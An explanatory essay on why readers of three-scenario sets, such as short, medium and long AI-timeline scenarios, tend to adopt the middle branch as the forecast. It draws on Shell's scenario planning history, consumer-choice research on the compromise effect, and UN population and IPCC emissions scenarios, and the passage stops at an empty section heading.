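# Why readers take the middle of three AI timeline scenarios as the forecast

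## The warning against three scenarios and its origin at Shell

Scenario planning prepares people for an uncertain future by describing several ways it could go, instead of making a single prediction. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it to discuss when advanced AI will arrive, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One format has three scenarios, with a short, a medium and a long timeline. Suppose an education ministry official who has to decide how to train teachers receives such a set, with invented arrival dates of 2028, 2035 and 2050. She reads all three and plans for 2035, although nobody told her it was the most likely date. The writers may favour 2028, or have no favourite at all. She has assumed that 2035 is the most likely because it is the middle date.

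Planners have warned for decades that readers take the middle of three scenarios as the forecast. The warning goes back to Royal Dutch/Shell, the oil group that brought scenarios into corporate planning in the early 1970s. A consultant later reduced it to a rule against presenting three scenarios. Shell's planners reached a narrower view, which had less to do with the number of scenarios than with what makes them differ.

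### Scenario, forecast and base case

A scenario describes one way the future could go. People use it to test plans, not to predict what will happen. Schwartz and Ogilvy (1998), in *Plotting Your Scenarios*, compare scenarios to hypotheses about different futures and insist that they are neither predictions nor strategies. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, similarly describe planners as working with a small set of contrasting, plausible scenarios rather than trying to predict the future.

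A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability. "Advanced AI will probably arrive around 2035" is a forecast, while "In the medium timeline, advanced AI arrives in 2035" is part of a scenario. Both sentences give the same date, so a reader can easily mistake the scenario for a forecast.

A scenario set is a group of scenarios that authors publish to be read together. In a set about AI timelines, each scenario is a branch, distinguished by the date at which advanced AI arrives or the speed at which AI improves. Branches that differ in one ordered quantity like these form a single-axis set and can be lined up from early to late or from slow to fast. The middle branch is the one with a neighbour on each side. Adopting the middle means treating that branch as the forecast because of its place in the set, without separate evidence that it is the likeliest.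 If the middle branch is 2035, an official who has other good reasons to expect that date is not making this mistake.

A base case is the scenario that the authors name as the reference or the most likely one. It can fall anywhere in the range, but in ordinary business usage it falls in the middle. EBSCO's *Scenario analysis*, an introductory reference article, lists a best case, a worst case and a base case that reflects the expected outcome. Anyone who has spent years reading investment appraisals has therefore seen many sets in which the middle scenario was the forecast. The OTexts textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* also treats "best", "middle" and "worst" as a usual presentation, but with the caveat that each scenario may have a low probability. The same layout can therefore appear with or without a forecast in the middle. The official's guess about 2035 is understandable, although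 the authors did not say that their middle scenario was a forecast.

### Two generations of scenarios

According to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began in the late 1940s to tell short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and the Hollywood screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios". Shell turned to Kahn's method after it became disappointed with its own planning. In 1965 it had introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, which covered everything from the oil well to the filling station and looked six years ahead. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985), an economist who directed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, wrote that managers had unconsciously designed the system for a world of "more of the same". Meanwhile, Shell's studies of the year 2000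 pointed to a break, in which sellers would come to dominate the oil market and the price would jump.

Wack complained that forecasts are right often enough for people to rely on them, but go wrong when the business environment shifts, which is when a company needs them most. As an example, he printed one respected oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. The forecast had an upper and a lower line, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside that range. Adding a low and a high figure to a forecast does not help much if all the figures rest on the same picture of the market.

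Wack thought most scenarios were flawed because they only put numbers on an uncertainty that everybody can already see, such as whether oil will be $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. He called these first-generation scenarios. A manager who reads one learns that the price might be lower or higher, which he already knew, but not what would push it either way, so he has nothing to exercise his judgement on. Shell came to use what Wack called decision scenarios, which start from an analysis of the forces that drive events and aim to change what managers assume about how the world works.

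His treatment of the oil exporters shows most clearly what he meant. The planners asked what they would do in each producing country's place. Iran's reserves were going to shrink quickly relative to its production in all the 1971 scenarios, so Iran had a reason to stop expanding output and seek higher prices. Saudi Arabia had ample oil, but in all except the low-growth scenario it would earn more than its government could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. When the planners sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and their capacity to absorb revenue, they found no country with plenty of both, so no exporter had both the means and the motive to supply the growth in demand that the oil companies' plans assumed.

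Wack called conclusions of this sort predetermined elements, meaning things that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin, after which one can say with confidence that something extraordinary will happen downstream at Rishikesh within two days. A manager who has followed the argument about Iran and Saudi Arabia knows a cause to watch for and can conclude that the price will rise, though nobody knows quite when. He could not have drawn that conclusion from a choice between $20 and $40.

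### Four scenarios, then six

In Shell's first attempt, in 1970, Wack and his colleagues at Shell Française built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its protected oil market or leave it as it was. Wack judged that the result was a collection of obvious and conflicting strategies, with no help in choosing among them.

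The first set for the whole group, in 1971, also had four scenarios. One was surprise-free, Wack's term for a scenario that continues what an organisation's managers already assume, and the planners took it almost unchanged from the old planning system. In another, the governments of the producing countries tripled their tax take, which reduced economic growth and demand for oil. In the third, the economy grew at half the surprise-free rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power gained at oil's expense. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use them.

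Wack did not put this down to timidity, since these people regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on an exploratory well. For drilling decisions they had geological theory, comparable rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the risk, but the scenarios gave them nothing similar. Both sets of scenarios failed even though they were well built by the counting rules of later consultants. Each set had four scenarios, and the French one had two axes.

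In September 1972 the planners tried again with six scenarios in two families. (Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), two former Shell people who interviewed nearly all the practice's surviving veterans for their history *Living in the Futures*, date the six to January 1973.) The A family began with a disruption of oil supply around 1975 and varied the response: private enterprise, government intervention, or no solution and hence an energy crisis. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow turn up, and the planners included it mainly to show managers how much would have to go right. One B scenario needed three miracles at once: large finds in every oil province, producing countries running down their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Another had the world muddle through, and Wack admitted he could not rationally justify it.

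Wack wrote that the A family had emerged as the most likely outcome, and Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two A scenarios, with the muddling-through world as a check. Top management paid attention this time, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that he had been improving a document when he needed to change how managers pictured the world. In a note to the 1985 article, he also blamed the design. He called six scenarios "far too many" and said none had a proper name to convey what drove it. For 1973 the team dropped the B family and made the disruption the surprise-free scenario, with two delayed versions beside it.

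### Wack's advice on number

*A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile published in the *Journal of Management Development* four years after Wack's death, reports his advice on smaller sets of scenarios. According to the profile, managers given three scenarios along a single dimension are tempted to pick the middle one as the most likely. Given two, one optimistic and one pessimistic, they are tempted to split the difference. Wack suggested using no more than four scenarios, and his ideal was three: the surprise-free scenario and two different worlds.

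That ideal makes it awkward to cite Wack against sets of three. He objected to three scenarios that are points on a single scale, such as oil at $20, $30 and $40. A manager given those three can plan on $30. If the $30 scenario is removed, he can still average the other two and plan on $30, a price that now appears in no scenario. Both responses are possible only because the scenarios lie on one scale. There is no obvious halfway point between a world in which producers hold back oil for their own reasons and one in which consumer governments take charge of the energy market. The profile quotes Wack as saying that decision scenarios describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world".

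Wack deliberately included a surprise-free scenario, the one that managers already believe and would most like to plan for. In his experience it rarely comes true, but managers who find only alien possibilities in a package will reject all of it. According to the profile, he also wanted it there to show how fragile current assumptions are. His recommended set therefore does contain a default, but the planners openly argue against it. A set of short, medium and long timelines has no such argument built in, so writers who doubt the medium branch have to say so.

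The profile is secondhand and gives no cases. Wilkinson and Kupers supply some of the missing history. Shell's early sets had six or seven scenarios, they write, and by the mid-1970s three were common, which tempted managers to choose a "middle way" as a best guess. From 1989 the company usually issued two. In the 1977 set, as they summarise it, "Convalescence", a slow recovery, falls between "Carter Miracle", in which the American president restores confidence and trade picks up, and "Relapse", in which inflation and conflict return. A busy manager probably planned for "Convalescence", though this is a guess.

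### Schwartz's axes and Roxburgh's four

Peter Schwartz ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, then brought scenarios to a much wider public through the consultancy Global Business Network and his book *The Art of the Long View*. His method avoids producing a middle scenario. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a workshop guide adapted from the book, describes the steps. A group lists the forces that bear on its question, ranks them by importance and by uncertainty, and picks the ones that score highest on both, usually two. It treats each force as a line between two extremes. A single line gives two scenarios, and crossing two lines gives a matrix with a scenario in each quadrant, none of which lies between two others on either axis. Once the scenarios are written, the group discusses which one its members find most probable and which they like or dislike, so that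 any leanings are discussed openly.

A group that stops at one axis still has two extremes, which Wack thought invite people to split the difference. FoAM concedes that the matrix's scenarios tend not to be very surprising. Wilkinson and Kupers point out that Shell's own people did not regard the matrix as central to their practice. The French experiment of 1970 used a matrix, and Wack dismissed it.

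Charles Roxburgh of the consultancy McKinsey gives the warning most bluntly in *The use and abuse of scenarios*, written in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. He tells planners always to develop at least four scenarios, because, he writes, "Show three and people always pick the middle one." He thinks four scenarios force people to discover which way they lean, and that two are too few unless one big factor dominates the situation.

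He has a separate rule against building scenarios on a single variable. Four scenarios can still break it, as in his example of what to avoid, which runs from "very good" to "very bad" in four steps. An even number leaves no scenario in the exact centre, so a reader who wants to settle on one has to choose one above or below it. With a second, independent variable, the scenarios no longer lie on a single line. Splitting the medium timeline into "fairly short" and "fairly long" follows the rule about number but breaks the one about variables, and readers would probably settle on the inner two.

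Roxburgh has seen managers do something like that. Faced with a range, they tend to choose the one or two scenarios just either side of reality as they experience it at the time, and they dismiss the outer ones as things that will not happen. This differs slightly from the complaint about the middle, because these managers are drawn to the scenario closest to the present, which is the middle one only if it was built around today's conditions. Kleiner, in strategy+business, describes a case where using four scenarios did not help either. At the height of the dot-com boom he worked with an internet service provider on four futures, three of them very promising. In the fourth, "Gruel", venture capital dried up. He could not get his clients to take Gruel seriously. He wrote later that if they had built up cash reserves for it, the firm might still exist.

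Roxburgh also argues that every set should have a base or central case, which seems to conflict with the warning against three scenarios. A former chief executive had suggested to him that scenarios were an abdication of leadership. Roxburgh partly agrees, because he thinks decision-makers deserve a specific view of the future. He therefore recommends that the authors make the most probable scenario the base case. The company should build its plan on that case, prepare contingencies for the others, and look for moves that are sound in as many scenarios as possible. If nobody can say which scenario is most likely, the authors should at least create a "central" case and be completely clear about how certain they are of it.

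The two rules are compatible. The rule of four removes the middle scenario, which readers would choose for its position, and the base-case rule makes the writers name the scenario they think most likely, so that readers can choose by probability instead. If the AI set had followed the base-case rule, the education official would know which branch its writers thought most likely, and it might have been 2028. The fallback, a "central" case that nobody can show to be the most likely, is weaker because it is very close to what the rule of four was meant to remove, and readers will avoid taking it as the forecast only if they take in the caveat. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell mostly avoided expressing a preference for one scenario over another, though Wack's remark about the A family suggests that the planners' preference was no secret in 1972.

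Adding more scenarios does not solve the problem. Roxburgh calculates that three uncertainties could produce 27 combinations, of which four or five usually remain as major possibilities. His firm, McKinsey, still lists paralysis from too many scenarios among the standard traps in *Sharpen your predictions* (2026), a newsletter for executives.

All of these rules come from practitioners' experience, not from an experiment in which some managers got three scenarios and others got two or four. Roxburgh presents his as personal convictions from 25 years of building scenarios and gives no count to support his "always". Wilkinson and Kupers rely largely on what Shell veterans remembered decades later. Several experienced people noticed the same thing, which is some evidence, but they are hardly independent: Schwartz succeeded Wack, Wilkinson and Kupers both worked at Shell, and Roxburgh treats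 Shell as the pioneer.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2017) ran three field experiments on a related question, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They found that working with several scenarios neither raised nor lowered experts' confidence overall, but that experts judged an investment more favourably when it did well in the scenario they were given and less favourably when it did badly. If the same holds for AI timelines, a reader who attends to one scenario will judge a plan by how it fares in that scenario, so it matters a good deal which one she attends to.

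Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested how the wording of instructions affected the outcomes people considered in a simulated planning exercise. Participants assigned extreme values to sets of driving forces, under instructions that referred to "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" outcomes. The values under "plausible" did not differ significantly from those under "probable", and only "surprising" produced more extreme ones. Shell's planners had relied heavily on the difference between a plausible story and a probable one. The participants were building scenarios, not reading them, so the result applies only loosely to readers, but it gives some reason to doubt that the education official would have planned differently if 2035 had been described to her as merely plausible.

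## Why readers settle on the middle branch

The paper orders its three branches by arrival date: 2028, 2035 and 2050. The 2035 branch is in the middle only because of the other two dates. If the paper had used 2035, 2050 and 2070, the same story about 2035 would have been the early branch. The education ministry official still takes the middle position as a sign that 2035 is the forecast. She may suppose that the authors put their own estimate in the middle, or that the outer branches only mark the limits. The ministry's teacher-training budget has room for one date, so somebody writes down 2035. Whoever opens the budget next year will see that date without the other two branches.

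The ministry can also plan for 2035 even if nobody there thinks it is the most likely date. Suppose the official gives each branch the same chance but has to enter a single date on the budget form. She can use the median, 2035, or the average, which falls between 2037 and 2038. A plan built on 2035 is therefore poor evidence of what the planners believe. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask people which date they expect and, separately, which date they would plan for.

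### Position, continuity and label

There are at least three explanations for why readers settle on the middle branch. The first is that people avoid extremes, so they choose whatever lies between the other options, almost regardless of what it contains. The second is that they choose the branch most like the present as they know it, as Roxburgh observed of managers who pick scenarios just "to the right and left of reality". The third is that they follow a label such as "baseline", "central" or "reference", which they take as a sign of which branch to choose.

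In many scenario sets, the middle branch is also the most familiar one and has the reassuring name. A consultant who watches managers choose it cannot tell whether they are responding to its position, its familiarity or its name. Separating these causes requires changing the set and checking whether the choice changes.

Suppose the authors call 2035 the "baseline", and suppose AI has barely changed the schools the official deals with, so that the 2050 branch looks most like the world she knows. The authors could add a fourth branch at the early end, for 2027, or they could keep the three dates and move the word "baseline" to 2028. The explanations then predict these choices:

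| Explanation | Original set | 2027 branch added | "Baseline" moved to 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 2035 | 2028 or 2035 | 2035 |
| Continuity | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Label | 2035 | 2035 | 2028 |

The entry in the continuity row depends on the reader. An engineer at an AI company who has watched the tools improve every few months may find 2028 the most natural continuation of the present. The official and the engineer will choose different branches from the same set if continuity is the main cause, and the same branch if position is.

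The usual names make such a test harder. "Medium" names the branch and also describes its position, so it would make no sense on the 2028 branch. An experimenter would need a word like "baseline", which can go on any branch.

The reason readers choose the middle branch matters to anyone designing a set of scenarios. Adding a fourth branch helps if readers are avoiding extremes, but not if they want the future to resemble last year. Removing the word "baseline" from the middle branch helps only if readers chose it because of that word.

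### The compromise effect

Most of the evidence that an option's position affects whether people choose it comes from consumer research. *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) reported 22 experiments with between 100 and 220 participants each, most of them business and psychology students. In one, 106 people chose between two Minolta cameras at $169.99 and $239.99, and split evenly. Another 115 people chose from the same two cameras and a third at $469.99. Of these, 57 per cent took the $239.99 camera, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive.

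Adding an expensive camera cut the cheapest camera's share by more than half, though one would expect it to draw buyers mainly from the next most expensive, since people who care about features might want either. Among people who chose one of the original two, the proportion taking the $239.99 camera rose from 50 to 72 per cent.

Simonson and Tversky attribute this to extremeness aversion. Shoppers compare the options with one another and give more weight to a disadvantage than to an advantage of the same size. The cheapest camera is much lower in quality than the most expensive one, which costs much more. The middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with either, so shoppers prefer it.

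Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had already predicted the effect and tested it on 372 marketing students. He ordered five calculators so that each had more functions than the last and a higher chance of needing repair, then showed different students different sets of three consecutive models. The 16-function model drew 48 per cent of choices when it was in the middle of the set, compared with 26 per cent when it was at the end. Across 11 products in five categories, a product's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of the 11.

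His battery test is the most suggestive for scenario sets. Students chose between a 12-hour battery and a 14-hour battery that was more likely to corrode, and 57 per cent took the 12-hour one. Other students also saw a 10-hour battery that was out of stock, and 66 per cent of them took the 12-hour one. When the out-of-stock battery lasted 16 hours, only 40 per cent took the 12-hour one, and the rest took the 14-hour one. The extra battery changed which of the other two people preferred, even though nobody could buy it. If timelines work the same way, a reader who dismisses the 2028 branch as hype may still favour 2035 partly because 2028 is on the page.

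People do not always choose the middle, however. When Simonson and Tversky offered several groups three dental insurance plans, 45 to 55 per cent of each group chose the most expensive plan, which had the best coverage, making it the most popular each time. With cassette players, 51 per cent chose a $39.99 model and 49 per cent a $149.99 one. When a $64.99 model was added, 48 per cent chose it, 43 per cent chose the most expensive and only 9 per cent chose the cheapest, so the middle model took most of its buyers from the cheapest.

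Simonson and Tversky call this lopsided pattern polarization. They suspect that quality counts for more because it is what the buyer wants, while price is only the means of getting it. Readers choosing among timelines could show the same pattern. An official who worries much more about being unprepared than about preparing too early might reject 2050 and still find 2028 as attractive as 2035. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) gives a further reason to doubt that an option always becomes the compromise by lying between the others.

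Simonson also studied what happens when people have to answer for a choice, a position closer to a ministry's than a shopper's. He asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would judge various purchases. They expected a middle choice to draw less criticism, but not to be easier to justify. Sixty-five said they would be more likely to criticise someone who tends to avoid middle options than someone who tends to pick them, though some described habitual middle-choosers as "wishy washy". A planner who chooses the middle date, 2035, can probably expect less criticism too.

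The evidence is less clear on whether expecting to be judged makes people choose the middle more often. In a pilot with 147 students, the compromise effect was significantly stronger among those who expected the class to evaluate their choices. In the main study of 372, the difference averaged 2.6 percentage points and was not significant.

### Ranges, labels and equal shares

Research on numerical ranges comes closer to the official's problem, because it tests what people believe about the values between a low and a high figure. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range*, ran three studies of how people picture the probabilities inside a range. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants saw a range with no information about how the probabilities were distributed, and said whether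 all the values were equally likely, the central ones were more likely, or the extreme ones were more likely.

When given only a range, participants divided fairly evenly between "equally likely" and "central values likelier", and few chose the extremes. Adding a best estimate led more of them to picture a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

Findings are mixed on whether people who are good with numbers are less likely to favor the middle. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate participants were more likely to see a bell shape, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate people, although more accurate overall, were more prone to infer roughly equal probabilities. There is therefore little reason to assume that the ministry's statisticians would read the three scenarios differently from the official.

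An older experiment by Johnson and Slovic doesn't fit well with the idea that readers choose a figure for its middle position or its label. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, they told members of the American public that a chemical in drinking water most likely caused cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the real figure could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one, perhaps because the subject was cancer.

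People's wishes and fears seem to affect how they read a range. *Seeing what you want to see* (Dieckmann et al., 2017) found that motives and worldviews influenced how people read ambiguous ranges, and that the effect weakened when the researchers made the correct reading clear. Three dates with no probabilities are very ambiguous, so a reader who already fears AI, or is tired of hearing about it, can easily choose the branch that suits her.

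There is some evidence that labels can mislead. In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) gave participants verbal ratings of uncertainty, such as "High" or "Low", in place of numerical ranges. The ratings drew participants' attention to information they might otherwise have missed, but some gave the ratings so much weight that they made choices at odds with their own values. It is plausible that readers also give too much weight to the word "baseline". This evidence is indirect, because rating an uncertainty as high is different from marking one scenario as the reference.

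Another bias works against favoring the middle scenario. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, studied people who had to assign probabilities to a list of possible events. They think people typically start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided up, which researchers call partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found it in five studies. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

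With three branches, the starting point is one third each. Suppose the official's evidence, properly weighed, would justify 60 per cent for 2035 and 20 per cent for each of the others. If she moves only halfway from equal shares to those figures, she gives 2035 about 47 per cent and each of the others about 27 per cent. The middle branch still leads, but by less than it should. If her evidence favoured 2028, the same bias would take probability away from 2028 and give some of it to 2035.

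If an author splits the 2035 branch into one for 2033 and one for 2037, readers who weight every branch equally will initially give the mid-2030s a probability of one half instead of one third, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Adding a branch to stop readers from favouring the middle could therefore make the middle of the range look likelier.

*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of Fox and Rottenstreich's (2003) experiments on partition dependence, mostly reproduced their results, though the effects were weaker and some items showed no consistent support. But the bias appears when people assign a probability to every branch, which an official who is only looking for a date to put in the budget may never do.

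### Experiments with scenarios

Few researchers have run experiments on scenarios themselves. When Phadnis and colleagues looked for earlier tests of whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, they found three, all with students as subjects. Two of these measured confidence, with opposite results. MBA students widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology undergraduates became more confident in theirs.

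Phadnis and colleagues ran studies at American transport agencies that were deciding what to build over the next 30 years. They invited shippers, carriers, planners and other experts, and assigned each at random to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of employers in every group. The experts read their scenario in advance, spent the morning discussing it and judging the projects, and saw the other scenarios after lunch.

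After a morning session with one assigned scenario, experts at a port changed 288 of their 404 judgments of projects. The scenario's effect on these changes was noticeable but not overwhelming. Of the changed judgments, 39 of 62 on projects that the group found useful became more favourable, and 48 of 70 on projects that it found wasteful became less favourable. Judgments the experts had been certain of beforehand changed only 37 per cent of the time.

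Another of their workshops is relevant to the single number in the budget. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and several more flexible ways of committing money. Specific projects made up 65 per cent of their recommendations before the workshop and 50 per cent after they had seen all the scenarios. Seeing the scenarios made the experts more willing to keep their options open, but they still recommended specific projects half the time.

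These workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. The scenarios came from crossing axes, so none was a middle branch. Some workshops used three scenarios and others four, but only because the number of experts varied. Phadnis and colleagues did not compare the two.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked people to forecast demand for a product and then decide how much to produce. Some saw only past demand, while others also saw an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. The second group forecast less accurately and made production decisions that were further from optimal. They appeared to concentrate on whichever scenario matched the latest demand figure, such as the optimistic one when recent demand was above average.

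This is the closest thing to experimental support for continuity. The participants had no middle scenario to choose. They could have taken a midpoint between the two they were given, but they seem to have chosen whichever one better fit the latest figure, which can easily be noise. By analogy, an official who receives the AI scenarios in the week of an impressive product launch may lean towards 2028, while one who receives them in a month with little AI news may lean towards 2050.

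Showing people opposite scenarios can also push their forecasts further apart. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked participants to forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Participants who also saw the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts than those who saw only one, although in principle a scenario about a different future should make no difference. In a set of AI timelines, the early and late branches might make each other seem more extreme in the same way, which would make the middle branch look more sensible. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't include a middle scenario.

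None of these experiments gave one group three branches and another group two or four, then asked both which future they expected. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) had participants recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with the help of a computer tool. It compared a version of the tool that presented scenarios with one that presented forecasts, but did not compare different numbers of scenarios.

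No experiment has yet tested whether offering three branches makes people choose the middle one, so the claim rests on planners' experience and on analogies with shopping. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give each of several hundred officials one version of a timeline set, varying the number of branches or which branch is labelled "baseline", and ask what date they expect and what date they would plan for.

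### Why dates differ from cameras

The analogy with shopping is weak for two reasons. A person who picks the $239.99 camera is expressing a preference, which no later event can prove wrong, whereas the date of advanced AI is a matter of fact. Extremeness aversion also depends on a trade-off. Better cameras cost more, and people choose the middle one because it is not very bad on either price or quality. Considered purely as beliefs, the dates 2028, 2035 and 2050 involve no such trade-off.

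The official does face a trade-off once she starts planning. If she plans for 2028 and AI arrives in 2050, she is 22 years too early. If she plans for 2050 and it arrives in 2028, she is 22 years too late. If she plans for 2035, she can be wrong by at most 15 years, as long as one of the three dates is right. Simonson similarly argues that the middle option has the smallest maximum error for shoppers who do not know the tastes of the people who will judge them. The camera experiments may therefore be better evidence of the date that goes into the budget than of the date anyone believes.

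The experiments may also be unrealistic. *The Limits of Attraction* examines the related attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular. It identifies only five studies that had shown the effect with options that were not highly stylised. Simonson and Tversky used catalogue photographs and real prices for their cameras, so this concern applies less to their work than to studies that describe calculators by two numbers. But a student answering a questionnaire about cameras is still in a very different position from an official who controls a budget.

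The official may be reasoning well. People who publish three dates often start with their own estimate and then add an earlier and a later one, so a reader who knows this can infer the original estimate from the set. She is still adopting the middle by the definition used earlier, because she relies only on the branch's position in the set, but that position may be useful evidence.

The strength of this inference depends on how authors usually choose their scenarios. Suppose she thinks that half of all authors put their own estimate in the middle, and that the other half choose dates for some other reason and are equally likely to favour any of the three. The chance that these authors favour 2035 is then one half plus a third of the other half, or two thirds. She can reasonably infer that they favour 2035, but whether AI will arrive around then also depends on how good their opinion is, which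 she cannot judge from the layout of the scenarios.

Simonson and Tversky tested a version of this defence for cameras. Shoppers might learn something about the market from the options on offer, for instance that $239.99 is not an extravagant price. So when Simonson and Tversky repeated the experiment, they first showed every participant the same five cameras, including the three from the original test, and then asked for a choice from two or three. The middle camera gained again, although everybody now had the same information about the market. At least for cameras, inference from the options on offer cannot be the whole explanation.

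The official has much less information than those participants had. She has not seen a wider range of forecasts, and the three dates may be all she knows of the authors' views, so she has more reason than a shopper to infer something from the order. Her inference fails if the authors chose the dates to test plans against a wide range of futures, or if they favour 2028 and added two later dates for readers who disagree. She cannot tell from the dates alone why the authors chose them, but they could explain it in a sentence.

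## What happened to low, medium and high sets in population and climate work

The education ministry official has probably used low, medium and high scenarios before, because anyone who plans schools needs to know roughly how many children there will be. The United Nations publishes population projections of this kind for 237 countries and areas, and has issued 28 rounds of estimates and projections since 1951. Climate scientists have shared common sets of emissions scenarios since the early 1990s, some with an obvious middle and some designed to have none. Unlike the students choosing cameras, readers in both fields had real decisions to make. But each new set usually changed the number of scenarios, their contents and their names together, so the history can make one explanation more believable than another but can't show which is right.

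### The United Nations' medium variant

A population projection needs assumptions about births, deaths and migration. The methodology report for the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes how UN statisticians model past changes in each country, draw on the experience of other countries in similar conditions, and generate several thousand possible paths. The medium variant uses the average of those paths for fertility and mortality, and the median for net migration.

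The high and low variants are much cruder. For the high one, the statisticians add 0.25 births per woman in the first five years, 0.4 in the next five and 0.5 from 2034 onwards. For the low one, they subtract the same amounts. The assumptions about deaths and migration are the same in all three variants. From 2034, a country with 2.1 births per woman in the medium variant therefore has 2.6 in the high one and 1.6 in the low one. The adjustment is the same for every country, whether its birth rate has been steady for decades or is falling fast. The three lines look alike on a chart, but only the medium is an estimate, while the other two show how a given difference in fertility would change the population.

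An error of half a child in projected fertility may be modest for one country but would be enormous for the world. If 25 countries of equal size each have a one-in-six chance of ending up at least half a child above the medium, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that their average is that far above is less than one in a million, because high and low errors mostly cancel out. Real countries do not vary independently, so the UN model links the fertility of countries that share a border, a region or a former coloniser, which makes a large worldwide error more likely. Even so, in a chart in the Population Institute's *Beyond 8 Billion* (2025), the high and low lines for the world run well outside the UN's 95 per cent prediction interval.

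A planner can use the probabilistic projections to see how likely a given departure from the medium is. For each country, the UN runs 2,000 projections, each with a different path of fertility, life expectancy and migration, and reports the ranges that contain 80 and 95 per cent of the results. The planner can look up a population that her country has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, whereas the high variant has no probability attached. The UN also estimates the probability that world population will stop growing this century, which rose from around 30 per cent a decade before the 2024 revision to about 80 per cent by 2024. The intervals still leave out some uncertainty, such as possible errors in the starting population.

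Many users still want one number. Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN's 2024 Population Projections* (2024), a campaign group's summary, calls the medium variant the UN's "most likely projection" and reports its peak of 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. The World Bank uses the medium figures as its own projections for economies where it relies on UN estimates. The UN asks users to look at the prediction intervals as well as the medium, but it also builds most of its other scenarios around the medium. The 2024 revision has thirteen scenarios, including one with no births to girls under 18 and one with no migration, and ten of the thirteen keep the medium assumptions about mortality. Adding scenarios has not made the medium less prominent, because most of the others exist for comparison with it.

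These users are mostly right. The medium is the UN's central estimate, and a reader who knows how the UN produces it has much better evidence for relying on it than its position between two other lines. Calling it "most likely" goes slightly too far, because the average of thousands of paths is a sensible central figure, but the population will almost certainly not follow it exactly. A planner makes a more serious error by building as many classrooms as the medium implies without looking at the interval around it.

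The UN variants are a poor test of why people choose the middle, because the label, the position and the UN's endorsement all point to the medium variant. Continuity is a little easier to test as an explanation, because the UN also publishes a "no change" scenario that holds fertility and mortality at their 2024 levels. Readers who just wanted the future to look like the present would quote that scenario, but Population Matters and the World Bank both use the medium variant. A demographer could reply that birth rates have been falling for so long that a further fall is the real continuation.

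### IS92a and the four families that followed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published six emissions scenarios, IS92a to IS92f, in 1992. It intended researchers to use the whole range, but IS92a became the usual reference.

IS92a had the third-highest carbon dioxide emissions of the six scenarios in 2100, which made it one of the middle two. The other, IS92b, was very similar. People settled near the middle even though the number of scenarios was even. But IS92a was also close to the scenario that the IPCC had called "Business-as-Usual" in 1990, and it was listed first. A modeller could have chosen it because it looked moderate, because it continued earlier work, or because the letter "a" suggested the main case.

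The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) gave readers less reason to treat any one scenario as the forecast. Its 40 scenarios were grouped into four families, called A1, A2, B1 and B2, according to whether priorities were more economic or environmental and whether the world was more global or regional. This layout is much the same as Schwartz's matrix. The IPCC declined to call any scenario central or most likely, and none of the names implied a favourite.

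Some of the scenarios became standard points of comparison anyway. A few years later, the IPCC's planners picked a high scenario for the next set partly because it resembled A2, so climate modellers could compare new results with earlier assessments. Researchers can therefore keep using a scenario because previous studies used it, wherever it lies in the range and whether or not anyone thinks it likely.

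### Why the IPCC's designers wanted an even number

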